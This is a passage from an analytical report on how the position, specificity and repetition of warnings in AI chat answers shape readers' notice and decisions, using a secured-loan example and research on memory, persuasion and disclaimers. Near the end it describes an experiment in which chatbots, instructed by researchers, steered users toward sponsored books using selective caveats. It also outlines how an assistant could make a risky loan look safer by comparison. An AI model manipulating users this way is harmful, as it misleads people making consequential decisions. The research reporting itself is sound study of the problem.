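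The 90% figure probably overstates the benefit of the middle position, because the box would have attracted attention anywhere. Even so, the bottom did better than the top, which seems to contradict the advice to warn early. One plausible reason is that a label at the top sits apart from the story, so readers skip it and start with the headline. A warning in the first sentence of an answer is part of the text the reader came for. The result is a reason to doubt banners above chat answers, but not to move the repossession warning out of the first sentence of the answer to the borrower.

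Participants in the experiments were also told to read the advertisement, so more of them probably reached the bottom of the page than would have at home. In a long chat answer, enough readers could easily stop before the end to outweigh a 20-point advantage in how often people notice text at the bottom.

Boston University's *Content Confusion in an Era of Fake News* describes a later experiment in which some readers saw a disclosure in larger, heavier type with a red box around it. Readers were significantly more likely to recognise the advertisement when the label was both explicit and visually prominent. A chat interface could copy this format for a serious warning, but the warning would stand out much less in an answer that already has bold phrases and headings in every paragraph.

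### Warnings that people see too often

A label that works in an experiment may work less well once readers have seen it a hundred times. When his study with Evans came out, Wojdynski said in the University of Georgia's *Despite growth, native advertising is still difficult for consumers to recognize* that recognition could change as native advertising became less novel and people became more attuned to it, which might mean that readers learn to spot the labels. Research on safety warnings gives more reason to expect readers to notice a label less over time, at least if its message never changes.

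According to Wogalter and colleagues, the more often people encounter a warning, the less likely they are to notice it the next time, an effect called habituation. It can spread to other products, since people are more likely to notice a warning when they first use a product than when they later switch to a similar one. Someone used to the closing lines of one assistant may therefore skip those of another.

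Cranor describes the same problem with computers. Some people in user studies had never noticed the lock icon that browsers displayed for secure connections, and an eye-tracking study found that most people didn't look for it. She also warns that frequent warnings about minor hazards could teach users to ignore similar warnings about severe ones. If so, an assistant that ends an answer about pasta with a caution makes its caution about a loan less effective.

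Even a gradual loss of notice can do a lot of damage. Suppose a hedge starts with a notice of 0.8 and each sighting reduces notice by a tenth of its current value. Notice would fall to 0.28 after 10 sightings and about 0.10 after 20. With the reach of 0.9 estimated for a short answer and the same weight of 0.5, G would rise from 0.64 at the start to 0.87 and then 0.96. This assumes that a prominent, specific warning keeps its effect, which seems reasonable when the warning is different each time.

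Wogalter and colleagues report that people learned more about the hazards of alcohol when the warnings on drinks labels rotated than when every label carried the same one. A warning that no longer gets conscious attention can still remind people of something they already know, so habituation doesn't remove every benefit. Such a reminder helps a driver who knows about drink-driving, but not a borrower who has never heard of repossession.

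An assistant writes each answer from scratch, so it should be able to vary its warnings easily. But new wording is unlikely to help much if the content stays the same. The drinks labels gave people new information when they changed. Switching from "there may be some risks" to "do consider the potential downsides" doesn't, so a regular user has no reason to read either warning.

### What makes people stop and look

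People do notice some warnings that lie in the path of what they are doing. Wogalter and colleagues cite an experiment in which 98% of participants noticed a warning on a file cabinet they had to use for the task. People are also more likely to notice, remember and comply with a warning if they have to move or handle it before they can use a product.

Cranor places software warnings on a scale from passive ones, such as an icon that changes colour, to active ones that interrupt the user's task. At the active end, Firefox refused to load a suspected phishing site (a fake page that steals passwords) unless the user clicked a link to override the block. She recommends active warnings when the hazard is severe and the user has to act, and passive notices when the hazard is minor or an ordinary user can do nothing about it.

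Interrupting people isn't enough by itself to make them read. In the NameDrop experiments, every student had to get past the terms of service to open an account, and the median student did so in 14 seconds. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch also cite a study of software licences in which making buyers click to agree didn't increase their engagement with the terms. Unlike a page of terms, which appears at every sign-up and covers nearly everything that might happen between a company and its customer, the Firefox warning appeared only when the browser detected a possible problem, and it concerned the particular site the user was about to open.

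Relevance affects who notices a warning as well as when. Heavy drinkers, young men, and women of childbearing age were more likely than others to notice the warnings on alcoholic drinks, and people complied more with a warning that included their own name. An assistant can make a warning more relevant than a label can, because the borrower has just told it about her cards, her car and her home. It can warn her about her own home instead of "any secured borrowing", which could apply to anyone.

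Specific warnings are also easier to understand and harder to dismiss. Wogalter and colleagues divide an effective warning into a signal word such as "Warning", a description of the hazard, its consequences, and instructions for avoiding the hazard. For example, they prefer "Severe lung injury can result" to "You could be injured". Of these four parts, the trailing hedge has only an instruction, which is to make sure the loan is right for her. The prominent mention also lacks a signal word, but it names the hazard (the home is the security) and the consequence (the lender could repossess it), and it gives the conditions under which the loan may still be worth it.

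Whatever surrounds a warning also draws attention away from it. *The No Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law* proposes making sellers put unexpected and unfavourable terms in a standard bordered box, with the most important first, and barring them from adding terms that customers already expect. The ban matters as much as the border, because sellers could otherwise hide a bad term among trivial ones in the box. In the loan answer that lists payslips, the lender's address, repossession and the valuation, a box around the whole list would make repossession no easier to notice.

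### Notice inside a chat answer

A warning in a chat answer is passive because the reader can skip it. Without a separate prompt, a writer can come closest to interrupting the reader by putting the warning in the first sentence of the advice, where anyone who wants the recommendation has to read the warning first.

The advertising study has the closest figures for how much less often readers notice a closing line. If the 90% who saw the boxed label represent readers of a prominent mention, the 60% who saw the bottom label give a notice value of 0.67 (60/90), instead of the 0.8 assumed earlier. For a short answer with a reach of 0.9 and a weight of 0.5, G would be 0.70. Some of the other 40% may never have looked at the bottom of the page, in which case the notice value already includes reach and G would be 0.67.

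Readers may be more likely to notice a sentence in the same paragraph as the advice than a label set apart from a story, because they are already reading the lines around it. But even if everyone who reached the last line noticed the hedge, its vague wording would keep G at 0.55.

Low notice is a bigger problem for a standard disclaimer, such as "AI can make mistakes", when it appears in the same place under every answer. It is more like the lock icon than a sentence of advice, and regular users have seen it hundreds of times. If notice had fallen to 0.10, as in the habituation example, giving the disclaimer the full weight of a plain warning would lower G only from 0.96 to 0.91.

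## How the order of points affects memory and judgement

If a borrower reads a warning in the last line, decides at once and isn't swayed by it, forgetting is probably not the reason. People who recall a list immediately remember the end best, and a bad point can count for more when it comes after the good ones. But a short delay can remove that memory advantage, and readers who think hard about a subject may be the least swayed by what they read last.

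### Recalling a list

In a free-recall experiment, a researcher presents a list of unrelated words and asks people to name as many as they can, in any order. Bennet Murdock ran a well-known version in 1962 with 103 students from an introductory psychology course, according to Simply Psychology's teaching summary, *Serial Position Effect (Glanzer & Cunitz, 1966)*. The serial-position curve plots the share of people who recall each word against the word's place in the list. It starts high (the primacy effect), drops to a long, flat middle and climbs steeply over the last few words (the recency effect).

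People seem to remember the first and last words of a list for different reasons. For *Rehearsal Processes in Free Recall*, researchers at Stanford recorded people rehearsing aloud as they studied a list. People repeated the early words more than the others, and the more they repeated a word, the more likely they were to recall it. They also tended to recall whatever they were repeating just before the test. The first words therefore benefit from extra practice, while the last are still in mind when the test begins.

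If that is right, a brief distraction should make people forget the last words but not the well-practised early ones. Murray Glanzer and Anita Cunitz tested this in 1966 with Army enlisted men and lists of 15 words. Some of the men recalled the words at once, and others had to count for 10 or 30 seconds first. After 30 seconds the recency effect had disappeared and the primacy effect was still strong, according to Save My Exams' *Key Study*, a set of revision notes. *The Primacy Effect in Short Term Memory* reports the same pattern in two follow-up experiments, where list length and the meaningfulness of the words affected recall of the early words, while delay affected only the late ones.

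A longer wait can even reverse the recency advantage. When researchers tested people again at the end of a session, on words from all the lists, people recalled the last words of each list worst, although they had recalled those words best the first time. But in four experiments with 60 undergraduates, Glenberg's *A two-process account of long-term serial position effects* found that the advantage survived a delay when people did a distracting task between one pair of words and the next. A conversation that someone returns to on and off over an afternoon is a little like this, so its most recent exchange may keep some advantage.

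The closing line is freshest in the borrower's mind if she signs straight after reading, but typing a question about arrangement fees first may distract her enough to remove that advantage. Word lists don't tell us much more about her case, because the words in a list are unrelated and equally important, unlike the points in an answer.

### Recalling a passage

Experiments with connected text have given less consistent results. Some found both primacy and recency effects, some found only primacy, and some found that position made no difference. Freebody and Anderson (1981), in *Serial Position and Rated Importance in the Recall of Text*, review these results and an explanation that Bonnie Meyer and George McConkie offered in 1973. In this explanation, a text is a hierarchy with main ideas above details, and readers recall the higher ideas better. Writers tend to put main ideas in introductions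 and conclusions, so an apparent effect of position may be an effect of importance.

Freebody and Anderson separated the effects of importance and position on recall. They asked 228 sixth-grade pupils to read passages of 250 to 300 words, about the length of a typical answer on compar:IA, and then write down everything they could remember. Each pupil read two or three of eight passages, with 32 to 45 distinct ideas per passage. Another 110 pupils rated the importance of each idea on a three-point scale. Importance and position were almost completely uncorrelated in these passages (r = 0.006), so their effects could be measured separately.

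Pupils remembered ideas early in a passage best, and those at the end somewhat better than those in the middle. They also remembered important ideas better than unimportant ones. In the statistical model, position accounted for 4.6% of the variation in recall, the upturn at the end for another 1.7%, and importance for 3.7%. Importance helped about as much late in a passage as early in it. Pupils answered an unrelated vocabulary question before they wrote anything, so the advantage of the last ideas lasted through at least a short interruption.

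These effects are small. About 90% of the variation had other causes, perhaps including how easy a point was to picture. A passage on trade laws ended by comparing a tariff to a fence between countries, and 23.6% of pupils recalled the comparison, an unusually high share. Another, about a Native American game called huta, ended with what the players wore. This detail hardly mattered to the passage, but 29.5% of pupils recalled it, far more than recalled the large contests mentioned in the same section.

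A plain warning has some of these qualities. "The lender could repossess your home" is concrete, and it concerns danger and the reader herself. Both subjects are on Roger Schank's list of generally memorable ones, which Freebody and Anderson quote. They also cite a 1980 study by Cirilo and Foss, in which people spent more time on the early parts of a text but slowed down for highly important ideas that came late. This suggests a borrower who gets as far as the repossession sentence at the end may well pause on it. "There may be some risks to consider" gives her nothing to picture and no reason to slow down.

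The hierarchy also helps to explain why a risk is easy to overlook in a list of minor details. When repossession comes third, after payslips and the lender's current address, its position marks it as a detail of the paperwork, and the reader may remember it as one. Moving it to the top of the list would give it some advantage from coming first, but it would still be at the same level of the hierarchy. These results come from eleven- and twelve-year-olds reading social studies texts, and adults with money at stake may well remember more.

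### First impressions and last words

The order of points can change how much weight a reader gives each one, even if the reader remembers them all. In 1946, the psychologist Solomon Asch read out lists of a person's traits. People who heard that someone was intelligent, industrious, impulsive, critical, stubborn and envious formed a better impression than people who heard the same list in reverse. Six words are easy to remember, so forgetting explains little of the difference. Asch thought the opening traits changed the meaning of the later ones, as "critical" might suggest good judgement in an intelligent person and spite in an envious one. Similarly, a warning may sound like a formality when it follows "Combining the debts is a sensible step".

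The delay before a judgement also matters. In 1959, Norman Miller and Donald Campbell presented people with the two sides of a damages trial and varied the gaps between them. The first side had the advantage when the second followed immediately and people gave their verdict a week later. The second side had the advantage when it came a week after the first and people gave their verdict straight away. A chat answer presents the benefit and the risk within seconds of each other, as in the first case, so a borrower who thinks the loan over for a week may be left mainly with the opening recommendation.

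In 1994, Curtis Haugtvedt and Duane Wegener varied how much an issue mattered personally to the reader. Readers with a stake in the issue, who think harder about what they read, were swayed more by the first message, while readers without one were swayed more by the last. Careful readers probably form a firm opinion from the first message and use it to argue with the second. Someone whose home is at risk should be a careful reader, which counts against leaving the warning to the end even if she is sure to read it.

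A number can influence judgement more when it comes first. In *Bias by Necessity* (2026), participants estimated quantities after seeing relevant information and an anchor, a figure that might pull their estimates towards it. The average estimate moved 51% of the way from the anchor to the true value when the anchor came before the information and 68% when it came after, so the early anchor had the stronger pull. The reported difference of 0.52 standard deviations doesn't match the study's means and spreads, which imply about 0.79, so only the direction is of much use here. For the borrower, an anchor could be a lower monthly payment in the opening sentence.

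Ubel, Smith and colleagues (2010), in *Testing whether decision aids introduce cognitive biases*, gave 663 women at high risk of breast cancer a decision aid, which is a guide to the options and their consequences. It covered tamoxifen, a drug taken to prevent a first cancer that has risks of its own, and presented the risks first to some women and the benefits first to others. Women who learned about the risks first thought more favourably of the drug, so the later information had more influence. On Haugtvedt and Wegener's account, the women should have been swayed more by what came first, because they had a great deal at stake.

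The order stopped mattering among women who also received information about competing health risks. People may rely on order when they have no other way to judge how big a risk is. An assistant could give the borrower a similar comparison, such as what usually happens when someone falls behind on a credit card and what happens when she falls behind on a loan secured on her home. The trial measured women's opinions of the drug, and order may shift opinions more easily than decisions.

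### A formula for changing one's mind

Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn set out a model in 1992 that predicts when the last point will weigh more. *Accumulating Evidence Based on Estimation* restates it as two equations, one for evidence against a belief and one for evidence in its favour, which combine into a single rule:

S_k = S_(k−1) + w_k [s(x_k) − R]

S is the strength of a belief on a scale from 0 to 1, here the belief that the loan is a good idea. S_(k−1) is its strength before the reader meets point number k, and S_k is its strength afterwards. The term s(x_k) is the strength of the point itself, positive for good news and negative for bad, and R is the reference level that separates the two, here 0. The weight w_k equals S_(k−1) for bad news, which therefore lowers a strong belief more than a weak one. For good news it equals 1 − S_(k−1), so a weak belief rises more than a strong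 one. The full model also multiplies each weight by a constant for the reader's sensitivity to bad or good news, but the examples below set both constants to 1.

Suppose the borrower starts undecided at 0.5, the saving has a strength of +0.6 and the risk to her home has a strength of −0.6. If she reads about the saving first, her belief rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8, and the risk then lowers it by 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, to 0.32. If she reads about the risk first, her belief falls to 0.2, and the saving then raises it by 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, to 0.68. The same facts leave her against the loan in the first case and in favour of it in the second. The table adds an omission and a vague hedge with a strength of −0.1.

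| What she reads, in order | Belief after the first point | Final belief |
|---|---|---|
| Saving only | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Saving, then plain risk | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Plain risk, then saving | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| Saving, then vague hedge | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Vague hedge, then saving | 0.45 | 0.78 |

The hedge lowers the final belief slightly more at the end than at the beginning. If g is the strength of the good news and b is the strength of the bad news without its minus sign, the final beliefs under the two orders always differ by g × b, whatever the starting belief S. Good news first gives [S + (1 − S)g](1 − b), and bad news first gives S(1 − b) + [1 − S(1 − b)]g. Subtracting the first expression from the second leaves g − g(1 − b), which is gb. The gap is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 for the plain risk and 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 for the hedge. Moving a vague warning to a better position therefore has little effect,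 because b is small.

Ibrahim and Shehata (1993), in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*, describe the mechanism as a contrast or surprise effect. They report that the model predicts strong recency when the evidence is mixed and no order effect when it all points the same way. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) tested the predictions for mixed evidence. The last item had more influence, especially when the items were further apart in value, as the gb formula implies. Recency persisted even after training meant to help participants understand the task.

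The strengths in the loan example are invented, and the rule assumes that the reader updates her belief after every point. People who make one judgement at the end have sometimes shown no recency effect, and someone reading a 70-word answer in one go may be closer to that case than to someone who forms an opinion line by line. The rule also assumes that bad news always lowers belief, although a minor drawback can sometimes raise approval.

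### AI summaries before and after the evidence

Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, tested how order affects judgement using AI-written text. They asked 278 American adults to imagine buying four products for a friend: a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags. For each product, participants saw the Amazon page, then read Amazon's AI summary of customer reviews and four of the reviews, in either order. The summary and the set of reviews could each be positive or negative. The researchers made the negative summaries by reversing the judgements in real ones, for example by changing a camera's fast autofocus to slow autofocus. After each of these three stages, participants rated their attitude to the product and their intention to buy it on five-point scales.

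Wang and colleagues measured how far AI summaries and reviews each moved the ratings in their own direction. In a model of the summaries alone, showing the summary before the reviews added 0.503 points to its influence on attitude and 0.442 to its influence on purchase intent. In a second model, which pooled summaries and reviews, the figures for showing the summary first were 0.250 and 0.221. All four are statistically significant. The pooled figures are smaller because they average over the reviews, which moved people about equally whether they came first or second.

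The first model also included whether the summary was positive or negative, so its coefficients give a predicted shift for each case, for a participant with an average prior rating:

| AI summary | Shift in attitude, read first | Shift in attitude, read second | Shift in purchase intent, read first | Shift in purchase intent, read second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 1.48 | 0.62 | 1.35 | 0.56 |
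| Positive | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.21 |

A negative summary kept only about 42% of its influence on attitude when it came second. Part of the drop may come from the design, because half of the people who read a negative summary second had just read negative reviews and learned little new from the summary.

This seems to contradict the belief-adjustment model, which predicts that bad news has more effect after good news, but the reviews behaved more as the model predicts. When the two sources disagreed, the reviews moved attitudes by an extra 0.672 points and the summaries by only an extra 0.083 (0.672 − 0.589). A source that comes first has nothing to disagree with yet, so the extra movement must come from the cases in which the reviews came second. Late information could therefore overturn an opinion if it was detailed and came from customers. A general summary by a machine had much less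 effect, and one participant wrote, "I listen to people over AI."

A hedge at the end of a chat answer resembles the summary more than the reviews, because it is general, comes from an AI system and follows something more specific. The comparison is loose, though, because the borrower gets her good news and her warning from the same source and can't prefer one source to another. Participants also had to rate the product after every stage, so they had to read everything and update their ratings step by step, both of which should favour the last source.

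Participants were poor judges of what had influenced them. The AI summary influenced them more than the reviews did in about 27% to 28% of cases, but they ranked it as more helpful in only 15.6%. Recording what borrowers choose would therefore be a better way to measure a warning's effect than asking them whether it affected them.

Search pages allow a similar test without forcing anyone to read. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search results on disputed health topics, with an AI summary at the top, in the middle or not at all. Summaries that emphasised harms moved attitudes against the practice in question, by 0.255 points more at the top than in the middle. If the two groups were of equal size, a summary in the middle had about half the effect of one at the top. For summaries that emphasised benefits,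 the difference was smaller and could have been chance. Placement had no significant effect on what people said they would do or on their support for related policies.

The experiment can't show whether people gave a summary in the middle of the page less weight or never scrolled down to it, because the results would look the same. Wang and colleagues came closer to measuring weight alone, and they found that being placed second greatly reduced the weight people gave the AI summary but barely affected the weight they gave the reviews.

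### A plain risk in the last line

The belief-adjustment model predicts that a reader who sees everything will be swayed more by a plain risk if it comes after the saving. In the model, her belief in favour of the offer ends at 0.68 when the risk comes first and at 0.32 when it comes last. The case for an early warning then has to rest on people who stop reading, careful readers who hold to their first impression, and decisions made days later.

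The example can be extended to include reach, the share of readers who get to the last line. Readers who stop earlier finish at 0.80, and those who read a plainly stated risk there finish at 0.32, so the average belief is 0.80 − 0.48 × reach. This equals the 0.68 of an early warning when reach is 0.25. For a 300-word answer, with a reach of 0.2 to 0.7 estimated from reading studies, the average would be between 0.46 and 0.70. For a short answer, with a reach of 0.8 to 1, it would be between 0.32 and 0.42. On this measure, a plain warning at the end does at least as well as one at the beginning in nearly every case, and much better in a short answer.

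Averages make the late warning look better than it is, however. At a reach of 0.25, three readers in four never learn from it that they could lose their home, and the fourth is strongly deterred, while the early warning tells everyone about the risk. If people sign only when their belief is above 0.7, the early warning would stop all of them and the late one only a quarter. If they sign at anything above 0.5, the early warning would stop nobody and the late one would still stop a quarter. Which order protects more people therefore depends on how strong their belief must be before they sign.

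The hedge has little effect in either position. A reader who reaches it at the end finishes with a belief of 0.72, compared with 0.32 for the plain sentence in the same place, so the hedge has a sixth of the effect (a drop of 0.08 against 0.48). Moving the hedge to the first line, where everyone would read it, leaves belief at 0.78. Replacing the hedge at the end with the plain sentence would bring average belief below 0.78 as long as more than about 4% of readers got that far.

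## Why a caveat that is read may still change little

A borrower can read the hedge, understand it and sign anyway. The values used so far for weight, the factor in G for how much a warning she has noticed changes her decision, were invented. Experiments on drug advertisements, shopping and AI writing tools give a better idea of what lowers weight, and some of them suggest that it can drop below zero.

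### Serious risks in a list of minor ones

The US Food and Drug Administration requires drug commercials to list frequent side effects along with severe ones, so a viewer can hear about suicidal thoughts and dry mouth in the same sentence. Sivanathan and Kakkar (2017), in *The Unintended Consequences of Argument Dilution in Direct-to-Consumer Drug Advertisements*, tested whether listing mild side effects makes the serious ones seem less serious. In their first experiment, 804 people listened to a real commercial for Cymbalta, a depression drug. Half heard the full 78-second commercial, and half heard a version three seconds shorter that left out nausea, dry mouth and constipation. People who heard the full list rated the side effects as less severe, at 5.43 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.62 among those who heard the shorter version.

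Inattention doesn't explain the difference, because people who heard the full commercial recalled more of the major side effects (3.18 against 2.78). People who recalled more of these effects rated the drug as more harmful if they had heard the shorter version, but recall made almost no difference to the rating among those who had heard the full one. These listeners remembered the serious effects but gave them less weight.

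The result held up in printed advertisements, in a one-page fact box and in a text that placed the side effects between the benefits. When the researchers pooled their experiments, the longer lists lowered severity ratings by 0.285 standard deviations, a small effect. In their explanation, people seem to judge a list by something like the average of its items instead of the total, so each mild item lowers the rating.

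One of the experiments shows roughly how much the mild items count. People rated a fictional sleeping drug at 5.85 when they read about four major side effects, including severe liver problems, and at 5.52 when the list also included headache and dry mouth. If they would have rated a drug with only the two minor effects at 2, a simple average of all six would be (4 × 5.85 + 2 × 2)/6 = 4.57, well below the actual 5.52. A weighted average matches the actual rating if each minor effect counts about a fifth as much as each major one.

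The drug had more major side effects than minor ones, but the loan answer lists three trivial points (payslips, the lender's address and the valuation) and only one serious one, repossession. If the borrower would rate repossession alone at 6 and each trivial point at 2, and gave each trivial point a fifth of the weight of repossession, she would rate the whole list at (6 + 3 × 0.2 × 2)/(1 + 3 × 0.2) = 4.5. Dilution might be weaker in practice, because a headache is at least a side effect, while payslips aren't a risk at all and she may ignore them.

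Moving repossession to the top of the list might not help much. In a separate test, Sivanathan and Kakkar put the mild side effects before or after the serious ones and found no significant difference in severity ratings (5.62 against 5.72). But when they printed the serious effects in larger, bold red letters and kept the mild ones in plain black, the rating returned to 5.84.

These experiments don't give a value for G. They compare a mixed list with a list of serious risks, which corresponds to T − P, but they don't measure O − P because they never include an advertisement with no side effects. The effect on decisions is also uncertain. People who rated the side effects as milder tended to find the drug more attractive, but the longer lists did not directly raise its attractiveness.

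### A small flaw that helps the sale

An adviser who admits a drawback may seem more honest, which could make the rest of the advice more convincing. Ein-Gar, Shiv and Tormala (2012), in *When Blemishing Leads to Blossoming*, found that a small negative can raise approval, though apparently for a different reason. They offered 235 students chilled chocolate bars at about half price. Some students saw an intact bar, while others saw a slightly broken one and heard the seller mention the damage. Students about to sit an exam bought more when the bar was broken (an average of 0.41 bars each, against 0.21 when it was intact). Students walking across campus bought fewer (0.25 against 0.43).

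The researchers had predicted this split. Someone who is distracted tends to form an opinion from the first few facts. A minor drawback makes her look back at those facts, and because the drawback is too weak to change her mind, the facts seem better than before. Someone who is thinking carefully counts the drawback against the product.

The order of the information also mattered. In another experiment, 136 people read a description of hiking boots and saw a picture of them beside a damaged shoebox. Distracted participants, who had to count how often they looked away from the screen, rated the boots at 2.17 on a scale from −3 to 3 when the picture came last and 1.45 when it came first. Undistracted participants gave almost the same rating either way. Ein-Gar and colleagues also asked 75 distracted people how honest and trustworthy the seller seemed, and the damaged box made no significant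 difference. But with about 25 people in each group, the test could easily have missed a modest gain in credibility.

The effect therefore needs a minor flaw, mentioned after the good points, and a reader who isn't thinking hard. Losing a home isn't minor, and the researchers expected a severe drawback to lower approval wherever it appeared, though they didn't test one. But "there may be some risks to consider" makes the danger sound minor, and it comes after the benefits. A hurried borrower might find the loan more attractive after reading that caveat, but this is much less likely after reading the plain sentence about repossession.

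The evidence for this is weak. The groups had between about 20 and 60 people each, most of the differences only just reached statistical significance, and the purchases were cheap or imaginary, unlike a loan secured on a home.

### Objections with and without an answer

A much larger body of research compares persuasive messages that include objections with messages that leave them out. Daniel O'Keefe pooled these studies in 1999, and *Persuasive Success and Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002) summarises the results. Compared with messages that left objections out, those that raised and answered an objection were more persuasive (average correlation 0.08 across 42 studies), and those that raised one without answering it were less persuasive (−0.05 across 65 studies). Allen, Hale and colleagues found the same ranking in an experiment with 17 different messages, reported in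 *Testing a model of message sidedness* (1990).

When about half the audience is persuaded, a correlation of 0.08 means a gap of roughly 8 percentage points, and −0.05 means a gap of roughly 5. The loan hedge raises an objection without answering it, so on average it should discourage slightly more borrowers than leaving it out would. An assistant could reverse that effect with a few reassuring words, such as "but lenders will usually work with you if money gets tight".

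The averages are a poor guide to any single answer. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reanalysed the 107 studies and calculated a prediction interval, the range where the result of a similar new study would probably fall. It ran from −0.277 to 0.273, so a new study could plausibly find a gap of 27 points in either direction. That is larger than the 20-point gap between omission and prominent mention in the loan example.

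The interval pools answered and unanswered objections, so it is probably somewhat too wide for either kind. The prominent mention in the loan example also partly answers the objection it raises, because it gives the conditions under which the loan may still be worth it. If that reassured enough readers, P would move closer to O, and G would be harder to interpret.

### Words that name no risk

The caveat "There may be some risks to consider" is true of a loan whether one borrower in a thousand loses her home or one in ten does. It doesn't specify how likely the harm is or how serious, so readers fill in both from what they already believe. A borrower who has just read that the loan is sensible will probably assume that the harm is unlikely and minor.

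Research on persuasion gives some support for being specific. O'Keefe and Hoeken report that specific recommendations were more persuasive than general ones (an average correlation of 0.101 across 18 studies), and that messages were more persuasive when they depicted a threat as more severe (0.116 across 55 studies). Both prediction intervals include negative values, so neither choice works every time. *Variations of Standpoint Explicitness in Advertising* (2010) also cites a 1991 advertising study in which leaving the conclusion unstated was more persuasive, contrary to the general trend.

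O'Keefe and Hoeken examined 30 choices that writers of persuasive messages face, such as whether to use humour or tell a story, and the typical average effect was a correlation of only about 0.10. The choice between a vague warning and a plain one may matter more than this suggests, because many of the 30 choices concern style, while the repossession sentence adds a fact that the hedge leaves out. Giving more evidence had one of the largest average effects (0.225), and it was one of only two choices whose prediction intervals were entirely above zero. The plain sentence should therefore make the most difference to borrowers who don't already know the fact.

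"Consult a professional" has the same weakness as the hedge. It tells the reader to do something without giving a reason, and she can't judge whether an appointment is worth any money and time it takes unless she knows what the professional might find. An assistant can also end an answer about a will, a rash or a loan with the same words, so they don't show her that this loan is more dangerous than the last thing she asked about. "Ask a debt adviser what would happen to your home if you missed three payments" sends her to the same person and also identifies the risk.

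### Warning people about the adviser

Some warnings concern the adviser's motives instead of the product. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested a warning of this kind in 2005. People estimated the value of coins in jars with help from advisers who had seen the jars more closely, and some advisers earned more when the estimates were high. People who learned about this conflict of interest discounted the advice, but not enough to offset the advisers' exaggeration, which increased when the conflict was disclosed. One explanation is that advisers feel freer to exaggerate once the people they advise have been warned.

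In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) ran a similar test with chatbots. They asked 2,012 regular ebook readers to choose a book from a large catalogue, using either a search page or a chatbot running on one of five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The software randomly selected one book in five to be sponsored. When participants used the search page, which put sponsored books near the top, 22.4% chose one. The figure was 26.8% when a chatbot listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, and 61.2% when the researchers instructed the chatbot to steer people towards sponsored books.

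Another group talked to the same persuasive chatbot, but the researchers warned them that it would promote some products, and labeled those books "Sponsored". In this group, 55.5% chose a sponsored book. The researchers had expected the warning to work, but the 5.7-point difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.47 after correction for multiple comparisons).

The warning may have had some effect. The researchers planned the sample to detect differences of about 10 points, and their reported margins of error are consistent with anything from a drop of about 12 points to a rise of about 1. They also ran the two groups a few weeks apart, in January and February 2026. But the warning clearly left most of the persuasion in place. Active persuasion raised the rate 34.4 points above the neutral chatbot's, and 28.7 of those points, or 83%, remained among people who had the warning and the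 labels.

Unlike the human advisers, the chatbots showed little sign of exaggerating more after disclosure. They used much the same tactics with and without the label, although they occasionally presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. The label's effect was weak mainly because of how participants responded to it. Only 35.1% of those shown labels correctly identified promoted books, on a measure that gave zero to anyone who reported no bias. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the label but didn't connect it to how the chatbot was arguing.

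This experiment tested a label rather than a buried risk. The warning came early and was easy to see, so it was more like a prominent mention than a hedge at the end of an answer. It disclosed the seller's interest but not what might be wrong with a book, and a bad choice of ebook does little harm. The closest equivalent in the loan example would be a notice that a lender runs the assistant. A borrower could read that notice and still not know that she might lose her home.

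The chatbots' own caveats may have influenced choices more than the label did. Under active persuasion, the chatbots often attached warnings or lukewarm remarks to books that weren't sponsored. Of the 11 tactics that Salvi and colleagues measured, this one best predicted that someone would choose a sponsored book. The chatbots chose their tactics in response to each conversation, so the tactic may not have caused the choice. Still, the finding suggests another way to weaken a caveat. An assistant could detail the drawbacks of an unsecured loan and then end with one vague caveat about the secured loan, making the secured loan look safer by comparison.

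### Disclaimers on AI text

Pop-up warnings can remove some of the doubt about whether people saw a caveat. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, asked people to write a paragraph on a political question and then edit an AI-written paragraph until it reflected their view. In a follow-up with 669 writers, some had to acknowledge a disclaimer before editing and again before choosing between the two versions. The disclaimers named specific effects, such as making a writer's political opinion seem more extreme.

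Without a disclaimer, writers edited 23.1% of the AI paragraphs and preferred the AI version in 57.8% of cases. None of the disclaimers changed either rate significantly. Writers cared about the subject, at least in principle, since those in the main study rated the acceptability of AI making their views look more extreme at only 35 out of 100.

Everyone in the disclaimer groups was shown the warning, so the result suggests that many people missed it, many gave it little weight, or both. People can click through a pop-up without reading it. Those who read it learned about a general tendency of AI text, and they could look at the paragraph in front of them and decide it was fine. They may also have accepted some distortion in return for clearer writing. The borrower can't check the danger to her home by rereading the answer, so a specific warning could matter more to her than the general one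 did to these writers.

Todkar's survey, which found no significant effect of disclaimer placement, is much weaker evidence. One student wrote it, and the 52 participants were mostly male and highly educated. They gave 378 ratings, or about 95 for each placement. The ratings varied so much that two placements would have to differ by about 0.36 points to reach significance in a simple comparison, and the largest difference was 0.28. The survey could therefore have missed a real effect.

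The outcome measure is a bigger problem, because participants who saw no disclaimer reported being influenced by it nearly as much as those who saw one. At most, the survey shows that short generic disclaimers made no large difference to what people reported.

### When a hedge does worse than silence

In the loan example, some of these effects could push T above 60%, and therefore G above 1. The table applies the effects from the persuasion research and two invented versions of the small-flaw effect, keeping O at 60% and P at 40%.

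| Effect of the closing words, compared with silence | Share who borrow (T) | G |
|---|---|---|
| Unanswered objection: 5 points fewer borrow | 55% | 0.75 |
| Answered objection: 8 points more borrow | 68% | 1.40 |
| Small flaw, seen by every reader | 62.6% | 1.13 |
| Small flaw, seen by only half of the hurried readers | 59.8% | 0.99 |

The last two rows assume that 70% of readers are hurried and 30% are careful. Seeing the hedge raises borrowing by 8 points among hurried readers and lowers it by 10 points among careful ones. If everyone sees it, T is 60 + 0.7 × 8 − 0.3 × 10 = 62.6%. If half of the hurried readers miss it, their contribution falls from 5.6 points to 2.8, less than the 3 points lost among careful readers.

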